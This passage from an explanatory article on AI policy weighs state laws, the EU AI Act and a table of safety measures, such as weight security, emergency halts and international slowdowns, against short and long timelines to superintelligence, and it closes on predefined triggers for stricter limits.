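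Three US states have passed safety laws for the most capable models, although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but neither it nor the state laws forbid building superintelligence.

### Measures that don't depend on the date

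Winter and Bullock argue that governments don't always have to choose between safety and innovation. They propose avoiding heavy regulation now while building the government's ability to regulate well later if necessary. Sorting the proposals by what they achieve on each timeline leads to a similar conclusion.

| Measure | If superintelligence is two years away | If it is twenty years away |
|---|---|---|
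| Secure weights and research secrets | Makes theft harder, if companies finish in time | Still protects them from spies and criminals |
| Outside assessment and incident reports | Gives governments some warning | Provides evidence for better rules |
| Emergency power to halt a project | May be the only strong tool ready in time | Costs little if unused, but officials could abuse it |
| Strict limits on research now | Buy time when it is most needed | Delay useful AI for years, and companies learn to evade them |
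| International slowdown or halt | Could prevent disaster, but may come too late | Expensive to maintain, and could collapse before it matters |
| Full speed without new safeguards | Leaves little protection | Brings benefits sooner and leaves time to add rules |

The measures in the first three rows are worth having on either timeline. The others are bets, but governments can prepare for them by training inspectors, negotiating with China and working out how to inspect data centres, without yet limiting anyone's research. A treaty would then take less time to put in place, so governments can wait longer before deciding whether they need one.

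Policymakers can also decide in advance what would trigger stricter limits, such as an AI that can do nearly all of a company's research. This avoids imposing the limits too early and having to agree on them during a crisis. But somebody has to detect the trigger in time, and METR isn't confident that Anthropic's current methods would reveal a rise in risk.
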